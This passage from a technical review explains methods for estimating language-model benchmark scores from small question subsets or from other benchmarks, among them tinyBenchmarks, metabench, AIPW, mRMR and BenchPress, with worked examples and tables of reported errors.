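| Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks | 395 | about 29,000 | 600 | 48 times |
| MMLU alone | 395 | about 14,000 | 100 | 140 times |
| HELM Lite, ten scenarios | 30 | about 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 100 | 805 | 100 | 8 times |

AlpacaEval is small, but GPT-4 has to judge every answer, so cutting it still saves money. With these subsets, the best methods' estimates differed from the full score by about 2 points on average. Even 30 questions per benchmark, 180 in all, were enough to estimate the Open LLM Leaderboard's overall average. On MMLU, the blended estimate was off by more than 4 points for only one of 99 target models, an extremely weak one.

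The researchers also ran a harder test, using the newest quarter of the leaderboard's models as targets and, for HELM, keeping all of a company's models on the same side of the split. Most methods still did well. In another test, with 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, anchor points based on raw answer patterns became much less accurate, while those based on IRT were only slightly affected. The researchers therefore used the IRT version for the small benchmarks they released, which come with a program that calculates the estimate in seconds.

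An average error of 2 points is small enough to place a model in a table, but often too large to show which of two models is better. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and independent, two estimates must differ by about 7 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neighbouring models on the first leaderboard were usually separated by a small fraction of a point. The errors of two similar models on the same subset will partly cancel, so the real threshold may be lower, but it would still be far larger than most of those gaps.

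Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve hard ones, and for models much more capable than the earlier ones. They recommended updating the subsets regularly with data from newer models. Since Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, that data has had to come from other sources.

### metabench

Kipnis and colleagues had far more source models than Maia Polo's team. After leaving out merged models and those flagged for contamination, they still had 5,055 models with results on all six of the first leaderboard's benchmarks. They started with 28,632 questions and reduced the number in steps.

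They first removed questions that more than 95% of models got right, questions on which results barely varied, and questions unrelated to a model's total score. Then, for each benchmark, they drew 10,000 random sets of 350 questions. For each set, they fitted a curve that converts a model's score on those questions into its full score, and they kept the set whose curve predicted full scores best for models held back for checking.

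They then fitted an IRT model with a single ability to each set of 350 and kept the most informative questions. The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates with HellaSwag, this is highest when the question's difficulty is close to the model's ability, and it rises with a. For example, a model with θ = 1 has an even chance of solving a question with a = 1 and b = 1, which gives an information value of 0.25. With b = 4 instead, the question is so hard for the model that the value is only 0.045. A question with a = 2 and b = 2 also gives the model an even chance, but its value is 1 because a is higher. Kipnis and colleagues divided the range of the source models' abilities into sections and took the most informative question for each, so that the test would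 work for both weak and strong models.

This left 858 questions, or 3% of the original number. The researchers used them to estimate the full benchmark scores with a root mean square error of 1.24 points, and the average of all six benchmarks with an error of 0.58 points. For comparison, a model's average score on 858 random questions would have a standard error of about 1.7 points if the model gets 60% right. Root mean square error counts large misses more heavily than the average error size, which Maia Polo and colleagues report. Metabench's average error size was 0.97 points for MMLU and 0.44 for the leaderboard average.

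Part of the accuracy comes from combining benchmarks. Models that do well on one of the six tend to do well on the others, so the researchers used a model's abilities on all six to predict its score on each. A single underlying factor had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the overall score.

Kipnis and colleagues say that they halved the error of tinyBenchmarks. The reported numbers support this, but the comparison is uneven because they had about 13 times as many models with complete results and chose their target models by a random draw that kept the same mix of scores. They also criticised tinyBenchmarks for fitting up to 15 abilities to only 395 models, which they said meant far more parameters than observations. That is true only if a whole model counts as one observation, since tinyBenchmarks had more than eight million individual marks and fewer than half a million question parameters.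 However, 16 parameters per question is a lot to estimate from about 300 right-or-wrong marks.

Other researchers have found larger errors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied the fill-in method from tinyBenchmarks to metabench's questions and reported an average error of 2.2 points on GSM8K with 237 questions and 2.7 points on ARC with 145. Metabench's own prediction curves might have done better with the same questions. According to *SparseEval* (2026), methods based on clustering or IRT are often off by more than 2 points with 100 questions, even when they have data from about 5,000 leaderboard models.

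A less prominent result in metabench makes it unclear how much the careful selection of questions contributed. At the stage with 350 questions per benchmark, the IRT-based estimate for HellaSwag had an error of 0.82 points, compared with 1.68 for the best random draw with a fitted curve. On GSM8K, however, the best random draw with a curve did nearly as well, with an error of 1.45 points compared with 1.42 for the IRT-based estimate.

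### Stronger models than before

That was one of two findings in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The study compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. The benchmarks came from HELM Lite, the Open LLM Leaderboard and an older collection of language tests, plus ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Each target model answered only 50 questions.

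Their main baseline chooses the 50 questions at random and uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum. It finds a weight for each question so that each source model's weighted marks add up as closely as possible to its full score. It then applies the same weights to the target's marks to estimate its full score. On a benchmark of 50,000 questions, fitting the baseline took 0.02 seconds, while the tinyBenchmarks blend took almost half an hour.

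In the first test, Zhang and colleagues drew the source and target models at random from the same pool. In the second, they used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in points for each test.

| Method, with 50 questions | Targets similar to the sources | Targets stronger than all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
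| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, fill-in only | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blend | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (described below) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, regression on randomly chosen questions beat both anchor points and tinyBenchmarks, and searching through 10,000 subsets added little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning to convert a subset score into a full score, and little from the choice of questions.

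For stronger models, the same regression was off by almost 14 points, three times the error of the plain average. Using 200 questions instead of 50 only reduced the error to 11 points.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the source models average 40%, and their full scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. A score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the highest subset scores are due to luck. The best prediction for a model from the same group therefore moves its subset score about 30% of the way back towards 40. If a model with a true score of 45 gets a lucky 52 on the subset, the prediction is 48.4, which reduces the error from 7 points to 3.4. But if a new model has a true score of 80 and gets 80 on the subset, the prediction is 68.

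The tinyBenchmarks blend avoided most of this damage. A model that solves nearly all of the questions gets a high estimated ability, even if no source model had an ability that high, and the blend also includes the subset score. But the blend's error of 4.7 points was no better than a plain average's, so using the response matrix did not improve the estimates for stronger models.

This test was harsher than ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues left out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, a gap that an organiser with an up-to-date table would not have. Still, the situation it imitates is common, since people test a new model largely to find out whether it is better than the existing ones. New leading models are also among the most expensive to run, so the temptation to shorten the test is strongest for them. The failure is easy to miss, because a regression that estimates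 a score of 80 as 68 still gives a believable number within the familiar range. Comparing the estimate with the plain average on a random subset would at least reveal the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a method that uses old results more cautiously, called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). The target model answers a random subset. A regression then learns from those answers to predict, from the source models' marks on a question, whether the target will get it right. The program makes such predictions for every question, but uses them only to correct for an unusually easy or hard subset:

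estimate = average on the subset + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

Here n is the number of questions in the subset and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose the target gets 80% of 50 questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. If the predictions average 78% for those 50 questions and 74% for the other 950, the subset was probably about 4 points easier than the rest, and the estimate becomes 80 − 0.95 × 4 = 76.2%. If all the predictions are 10 points too low, that error cancels out in the subtraction.

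AIPW beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by an average of only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. It also worked better for targets whose right and wrong answers resembled those of the source models.

The paper overstates its case when it claims that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models. In its own averages, a plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, while regression on 50 had an error of 2.9. The claim is roughly right at larger sample sizes, where 200 random questions gave an error of 2.1 points, about the same as the best methods with 100.

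### Choosing questions for a regression

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agreed that regression was the right tool but disputed the claim that the choice of questions hardly matters. Statisticians have long studied feature selection, the task of picking a few useful variables out of thousands for a regression. Here, each question is a variable and each source model is a data point.

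They chose an existing rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It looks for questions that reveal a lot about a model's full score but don't repeat what the chosen questions already reveal. Both parts use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The first question chosen is the one with the most information about the full score. After that, the program keeps adding the question with the highest value of

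I(question, full score) / average I(question, each question already chosen)

Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.30 and an average overlap of 0.20 with the chosen questions, and another has a relevance of 0.20 and an average overlap of 0.05. Dividing relevance by overlap gives 1.5 for the first and 4 for the second, so the program picks the second, although the first would be a better predictor by itself.

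Bowyer and colleagues predicted the full score with a form of ridge regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. Solving both questions in a pair can therefore change the prediction by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. This helps because each right-or-wrong mark carries little information on its own.

They tested the method on 448 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and about 80 from HELM Lite. With 30 source models and 5% subsets, it made smaller errors and ranked the models more accurately than rival methods did. A 5% subset is about 27 questions for IFEval and 600 for MMLU-Pro, so on the larger benchmarks these tests are much longer than tinyBenchmarks. The new form of regression also improved predictions from anchor points and from the tinyBenchmarks subsets, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the prediction step was the weaker part of earlier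 methods.

Choosing the questions well still helped. With 10% subsets of the leaderboard's benchmarks, the typical error was 1.9 points for mRMR and 2.3 for the best of 10,000 random subsets using the same kind of regression. Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings was 0.84 for mRMR and 0.77 for a plain average of random questions, so about 8% of model pairs were in the wrong order with mRMR and 12% with the plain average.

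The program mostly picked questions of medium difficulty, much as Ndzomga did for agent tasks, whereas Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks choose questions that represent the benchmark's whole range. Medium-difficulty questions best separate the source models. They are not typical of the benchmark, but the regression can correct for that, which a plain average cannot do.

The experiments also bear on the argument between Kipnis's and Maia Polo's teams. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the number of abilities in the tinyBenchmarks method, a single ability usually gave the best results. They had at most 50 source models, though, so using several abilities might still help when there are hundreds.

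mRMR works poorly when there are very few source models. With 15, it has only 15 marks for judging each question, so some of the several thousand questions will match the full scores by luck. tinyBenchmarks, which selects a broad range of questions, had smaller errors here but still ranked the models poorly. On tests with graded marks, such as scores for summaries, mRMR was no more reliable than searching through random subsets.

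If the source models' answers to a benchmark haven't been published, the organiser also has to pay to run those models. Assuming all models cost the same to run, running 30 source models in full and testing each new model on a 5% subset becomes cheaper than testing every new model in full only from the 32nd new model. Few leaderboards of expensive models get that many new entries before their benchmarks become saturated.

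Bowyer and colleagues tested stronger target models in an appendix. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the top 30% of models as targets. They drew the 30 source models from either the weakest half or the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap between sources and targets. These are the typical errors, in points, with 10% subsets.

| Method | Targets similar to the sources | Sources from the weakest 70% | Sources from the weakest 50% |
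|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, regression with pairs | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression with pairs | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blend | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The method that was best for similar models was among the worst for stronger ones, even without the gap. With source models from the weakest half, it reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of stronger models, while a plain average over random questions reversed an eighth. Questions that separated the weaker models well may be too easy to separate the strong ones.

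So the reply does not answer the main objection, as Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. They designed the method for developers who want to test many versions of a model during training or compare settings, and the evidence for that use is good. The method also worked on unfamiliar model families. When they left out all the models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, and used them as targets, the error stayed at 1.9 points. Accuracy seems to depend more on whether the new model's score lies within the range of the source models' scores than on who made it.

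### Fewer new answers to learn from

Testers could also choose each question during the test, based on the model's answers so far. A strong model would quickly move on to hard questions, as in some computer-based exams for people. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on MMLU and got better estimates, but their program took more than five minutes to run. Even with a perfect choice of questions, testers would need reliable values of a and b for the hardest questions, and few or none of the source models may have solved those.

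Better data on hard questions would have to come from recent models, but researchers still rely heavily on Hugging Face's old files. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (October 2026) uses the archived answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. It aims to improve score estimates for individual subjects, some of which have only 91 questions, by using information from the other subjects. Its conclusions may hold for newer models, but MMLU is saturated, so the leading models give few wrong answers to analyse.

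Other recent work tries to do without a complete response matrix. No single organisation now runs thousands of models on the same questions, so the available records are patchy, and two models may have no question in common. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (November 2026) compares models by the content of their stored answers, which a program converts into lists of numbers, so two models can be identified as similar even if they answered different questions. The paper includes a proof that, under its assumptions, the method needs no more questions than methods that only use answers to shared ones. It also uses this approach to estimate a model's score on a benchmark where the model has no results, based on the rest of the table.

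## BenchPress: predicting one benchmark's score from others

With tinyBenchmarks, a new model still has to answer some questions from every benchmark. Skipping whole benchmarks would save more, if an evaluator could predict the missing scores from the known ones. That requires models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others, as they did on the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from that leaderboard. The average correlation between two tests was 0.84, and a single underlying factor explained 85% of the variance in scores. A second factor raised this only to 87%. But most of the tests were MMLU subjects with the same format, so strong correlations are unsurprising.

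In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a revised study that removed many near-duplicate models and tested the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation fell to 0.73 and the general factor's share to 66%, still above the 40 to 50% typical of human intelligence tests. Later papers sometimes confuse the two versions and report the earlier figure of 85% for the 591 models.

### What a factor is

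A factor is a number that describes a model and helps explain its scores on many tests. In this invented score matrix, one factor, called ability, explains all the scores.

| Model | Ability | Knowledge (50 + 10 × ability) | Mathematics (40 + 20 × ability) | Coding (30 + 15 × ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Birch | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Cedar | −1 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

If a new model, Elm, scores 65 on the knowledge test, its ability must be 1.5. An evaluator can then predict scores of 70 in mathematics and 52.5 in coding without running either test.

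Suppose models also differ in how much they lean towards coding, and each unit of this leaning adds 5 points to the coding score and subtracts 5 from the mathematics score. With a leaning of 1, Elm would get 65 in mathematics and 57.5 in coding. The knowledge score gives no information about the leaning, so the evaluator needs at least one more score to predict the rest.

Even a strong factor leaves large errors. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points and a factor explains 85% of the variance, the errors have a standard deviation of 20 × √0.15 = 7.7 points. If the factor explains 66%, the standard deviation of the errors is 11.7 points.

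### Gathering the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, of Microsoft Research, wrote BenchPress to predict missing scores for recent models, including closed ones. Because no single organisation had run all these models on the same tests, they compiled a score matrix from public sources.

BenchPress started with the release posts and technical reports of a few models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These documents usually compare a model with its rivals, so the search moved to each rival's documents and continued until no new models appeared. BenchPress then added scores from public leaderboards. Where sources disagreed, it gave priority to the developers' documents.

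By May 2026, BenchPress's data covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but included only 7.6% of the possible scores. The researchers merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, because predicting a model's score from the same model's score at a slightly different setting would be too easy. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 2,604 scores across 84 models and 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of those possible.

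The rest is empty mainly because developers choose which benchmarks to report, and newer models often have results on different benchmarks from older ones. The gaps are therefore not random. Popular models have many scores on popular benchmarks, while predictions for other combinations of model and benchmark are based on fewer scores.

### Are two factors enough?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors, and found that two factors gave the lowest error. They repeated the test on each of the 17 newest models, leaving the other 16 out of the matrix. Two factors again did best on the transformed scale that BenchPress uses, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on raw scores.

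They also looked at blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, one factor explained 78% of the variance and two explained 91%. In three other blocks, two factors explained at least 95%.

The blocks are weak evidence because they are small. One has only six models, and five factors would explain any set of scores for six models perfectly. The test with hidden scores is more convincing, but it shows only how many factors are useful for prediction. A third factor could be real and still make predictions worse, because three quarters of the matrix's scores are missing and the rest are too few to estimate that factor well.

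One of the two factors resembles general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are at the top, and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B are at the bottom. The other factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

### From known scores to a prediction

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log-odds:

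log-odds = log(s / (100 − s))

A score of 50 becomes 0, 55 becomes 0.20, 90 becomes 2.20 and 95 becomes 2.94. The step from 90 to 95 is nearly four times as large as the step from 50 to 55, which makes sense because going from 90 to 95 halves the model's errors. Results on a different scale, such as chess-style ratings, stay as they are. The program then subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all benchmarks have a similar spread.

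It builds each prediction from averages and a correction:

prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark. BenchPress finds them with alternating least squares, which holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while finding the best numbers for the models, then holds the models' numbers fixed while improving the benchmarks', and repeats.

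Here is a tiny example with one factor and no offsets. Each entry should equal the model's number times the benchmark's number.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | 2 | missing |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The calculation starts with every benchmark's number set to 1. The best number for Ash is then 3, the average of its scores of 4 and 2, and the best for Birch is 2. With those fixed, the number for coding should make 3 × coding close to Ash's score of 4 and 2 × coding close to Birch's score of 2. The value with the smallest squared error is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2)/(3² + 2²) = 1.23. The same calculation gives 0.62 for mathematics and 1.5 for web research, so the prediction for Ash's missing score is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

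Another round gives 5.3, the next gives 5.7, and the prediction approaches 6. Under this model, 6 is the right answer because Ash's known entries are exactly twice Birch's.

BenchPress adds a small penalty for large u's and v's to avoid extreme predictions based on only a few scores. It averages the results from ten random starting points and then reverses the conversions. For instance, if a benchmark's log-odds average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2, a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4, or a score of 80%.

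### How far off the predictions are

BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Always guessing the benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that guess for the model's overall strength reduced the error to about 8. BenchPress therefore captures some information about a model's particular strengths.

A median error doesn't show how large the worst half of the errors are. The prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the true scores. A model predicted to score 70 could easily score 58 or 82.

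Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. With model and benchmark names visible, its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's. Without the names, the error was 4.7 points, so GPT-5.5 may have relied partly on memorized published results or the models' reputations.

Next, they looked for the five benchmarks that best predict all the others. The program picked GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming-contest rating), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predictions from these five scores alone had a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, consisting of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (a coding test), MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points.

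These figures are too favourable for two reasons. The program chose the benchmarks using the same scores it then used to measure the error. The median also includes the five known scores, each with an error of zero. The average model in the matrix has 31 scores, so for such a model 3.93 would be the median of five zeros and 26 prediction errors, and the median of those 26 alone must be higher.

In a stricter test, BenchPress predicted scores for 27 models released in 2025, using only data on older models and a few randomly chosen scores of the new one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. The known scores again count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten known, its median error is the smallest error among the 11 scores BenchPress had to predict. The 2.57 is therefore nearly useless as a guide to accuracy,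 while the 4.83 is only somewhat too low.

### What the five-point margin leaves out

BenchPress could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. To test this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in each benchmark's hidden scores with predictions and compared every pair of models in which at least one score was predicted.

| Smallest true gap counted | Pairs in the right order | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
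| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

The best figure, 92.1%, excludes the 23% of pairs that are less than five points apart. The first and last rows imply that BenchPress got only about 56% of those close pairs right, not much better than chance. This estimate is rough because the percentages are medians across benchmarks.

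Leaderboard readers most often need help comparing models with close scores. GLM-5 and GPT-5 were 0.14 points apart in the OpenCompass average, and less than 3 points apart on each of the six benchmarks. BenchPress's predictions are typically off by 4.6 points, so they cannot show which of the two did better on any of those benchmarks. BenchPress also identified only 72% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

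BenchPress is better suited to deciding which tests are worth running. A team that needs a model with at least 60% on some benchmark can probably rule out one with a predicted score of 25%. The team can also concentrate on the more reliable predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small program to estimate a prediction's likely error from the amount of data available and how much different prediction methods disagreed. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

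Predictions were better for models and benchmarks with many known scores, and for models that closely resembled others in the matrix. Scores were easier to predict for strong reasoning models than for weaker models or those without reasoning. BenchPress predicted new models' scores better when it had learned from fairly recent models.

### Other collections, and the authors' limits

To check that the method didn't depend on their own matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried it on results from HELM and Every Eval Ever. The latter, from Jan Batzner and colleagues in 2026, is a community collection of AI evaluation results recorded in a common format. The table compares BenchPress's median error with that of a simple guess, which is the benchmark's average in the original matrix and its median in the other two.

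| Source | Models | Benchmarks | BenchPress | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 84 | 133 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| HELM | 83 | 207 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 | 498 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The method works on other data, but its lower error on HELM is less impressive than it looks because a simple guess was off by only 4 points there.

Some of the error in the original matrix comes from the scores themselves, because developers and outside testers used different prompts, reasoning settings and harnesses. BenchPress predicts the score that public sources would probably report, which may differ from the result of a careful new test.

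The matrix also records scores at only one point in time. An August 2026 update had 129 models and 253 benchmarks after the same filtering. The method still worked, with a median error of 4.4 points, but the authors advise choosing the five benchmarks again whenever the matrix changes.

They also warn that a benchmark with a predictable score may still be worth running. Running it can show which questions a model fails, or whether the model has seen them before. If a model has memorised the answers to one benchmark, a prediction from its other scores will miss the suspiciously high result. Benchmarks also influence what developers try to improve, and a benchmark loses that influence if nobody runs it.

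### Choosing which benchmarks to run

We can be less sure that the choice of benchmarks matters than the list of five suggests. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) compared several ways of choosing benchmarks on 11 score matrices. He chose the benchmarks using 90% of the models and tested the predictions on the rest, which avoids the main weakness of the BenchPress result.

He recommends a rule called facility location, which selects benchmarks so that every benchmark in the collection has a good stand-in among them. Suppose a collection has three nearly identical chemistry tests and one test that resembles nothing else. Running one chemistry test helps predict the scores on the other two, but running the unusual test doesn't help predict any others. Rules that favor the most new information tend to select the unusual test, and the benchmarks they selected predicted the remaining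 scores less well.

The table shows how well five benchmarks predicted the other scores, measured as the share of variance explained. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Score matrix | Facility location | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.77 | 0.74 |
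| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Earlier BenchPress matrix, 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Of these differences, only the one on MMLU was statistically significant. On the BenchPress data, none of the rules did significantly better than chance, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to show which benchmarks' scores are correlated. Another rule was expected to explain 76% of the variance in that data but did slightly worse than guessing the averages.

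Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar problem in their own data. Scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had been tested on both.

Smola used a smaller matrix and a simpler prediction method, so his result doesn't refute the errors reported for BenchPress. But it casts doubt on the claim that BenchPress's five benchmarks are much better than five others. With good data, choosing carefully helps most when the test must be very small. When whole MMLU subjects were selected with a limit of 1% of the questions, those chosen by a version of facility location that accounts for the number of questions in each subject explained 84% of the variance, compared with 71% for random subjects.

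### What a set of benchmarks misses

Two factors can describe a table of very different models and still miss what separates the best ones. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this with the effective number of dimensions:

effective dimensions = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

Here k is the number of benchmarks, and each λ is the variance along one independent direction in the scores. If four benchmarks always agree, the λs are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the formula gives 16/16 = 1. If they are unrelated, all four λs are 1 and the result is 16/4 = 4.

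| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Top half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Both Open LLM Leaderboards combined | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The number is higher among strong models because excluding weak models removes much of the difference in general capability. The remaining differences are more varied, so a prediction based mainly on general capability will miss more of them. Some of the increase may also come from noise, since random errors make the scores of similar models look less related.

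The 12 benchmarks still measure fewer than five separate things. To see how much the ranking depends on which benchmarks are included, Wang split them at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model came first in each group, and on average almost three of the top five models differed. Random errors in closely matched scores probably explain part of this. Even so, a model's coming first on six benchmarks is weak evidence that it is the best overall.

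Wang's main claim is much stronger. It holds that no ranking of two models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard is secure unless they are at least 21.2 standardised units apart. But the model furthest from the average is only 5.05 units away from it, so no two models can be more than 10.1 units apart. Taken literally, the rule would mean that even the strongest model can't be securely ranked above the weakest. The threshold comes from a worst-case calculation and is weak evidence of how often real rankings are wrong.

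Wang also looked for a smaller set and found that seven of the 12 benchmarks covered 90% of what all 12 measure. Neither this method nor BenchPress can detect an ability that none of the benchmarks test.

### Ability, size or training

Researchers disagree about why benchmark scores are correlated. Ilić and Gignac see evidence of a general ability, though they avoid calling it general intelligence, partly because their tests did not cover spatial skills. They had expected four separate abilities, including reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but could not fit that structure to the data. Besides the general ability, they found only one other, which covered both knowledge and reading.

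Kearns argues that such a factor largely reflects model size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods designed for human intelligence tests leave out model size, and its effect can then appear as a general factor. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, the abilities influence test scores, and each test has its own error.

Kearns compared the new model with a standard factor model, using the second Open LLM Leaderboard's results on 19 BBH tasks. The new model fitted better on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method that estimates abilities without allowing for errors in individual tests.

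Size is clearly part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size had a correlation of 0.54 with general ability, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for only 29% of the variation in ability. The true share may be somewhat higher because the relationship is curved, with the fastest gains among models below 10 billion parameters. Companies haven't disclosed the sizes of most models in the BenchPress matrix, which makes the idea hard to test on the leading ones.

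Training is a third possible cause. Companies train their models for similar kinds of task, and a company that invests heavily in mathematics, coding and web research will raise many scores at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt that links the factor separating kinds of task to how much a model has been trained on them.

A score matrix alone cannot answer this question, because the companies that build the largest models also tend to have the most data and the best training methods. It can show whether there are separate, narrower abilities. Kearns points out that if mathematics tests correlate with history tests as strongly as with each other, there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted, BenchPress's predictions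 did not get detectably worse.

If shared training habits produce much of the pattern, it might not hold for a model trained in an unusual way. BenchPress would then be least reliable for the models whose results are hardest to guess.
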